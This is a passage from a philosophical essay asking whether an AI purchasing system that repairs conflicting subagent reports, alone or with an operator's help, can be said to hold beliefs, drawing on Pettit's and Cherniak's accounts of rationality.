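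Still, a conflict between two subagents' reports is the sort of problem they describe, because it falls outside both subagents' tasks. Their results give the company reason to make one agent responsible for the store's consistency and let it edit any entry, and to doubt that telling every subagent to watch for conflicts would work as well. The company could test this by planting conflicts and counting how many the system resolves correctly under each arrangement.

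### Repairs from outside

Suppose the purchasing system never resolves a conflict itself, but an operator corrects the conflicts in its store every evening. The system's orders might then be fully consistent, but it is less clear whether the system would deserve any credit for this.

A group or system can still count as having beliefs if others help it find its contradictions. People often learn from a friend that they have contradicted themselves, and Pettit's standard for groups capable of explicit reasoning allows for such help. Whoever gets the help must still see the problem and change their own mind. If the operator tells the coordinating model about the conflict, and the model checks the documents and corrects the store, the operator has detected the contradiction and the system has repaired it. If the operator deletes the audit result and the system does nothing, the system is more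 like Pettit's parcel robot after an engineer has rewritten its rules.

Some systems share the work of repair with people. LatticeMind, which keeps track of software projects, weighs evidence by a ranking its designers chose in advance. Changes to the code count for more than people's notes, for instance. LatticeMind applies this ranking to conflicts its designers have never seen, so it is closer to a person using a habit that a teacher taught them than to a person whose teacher corrects every answer. A system that notices a conflict, holds the order and asks an operator to decide also does part of the work itself, just as a person who looks up a date still revises their own belief.

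Cherniak's condition concerns what an agent would do if inconsistencies arose, so the company could test the system by running it without an operator for a month. If the system kept finding conflicts and holding the affected orders, it already met part of the condition without the operator's help. If contradictions piled up until its orders no longer followed any pattern, the consistency had belonged to a larger system that included the operator. In that case, we could still say that the company believed S was approved, since the operator works for the company, but not that the software did.
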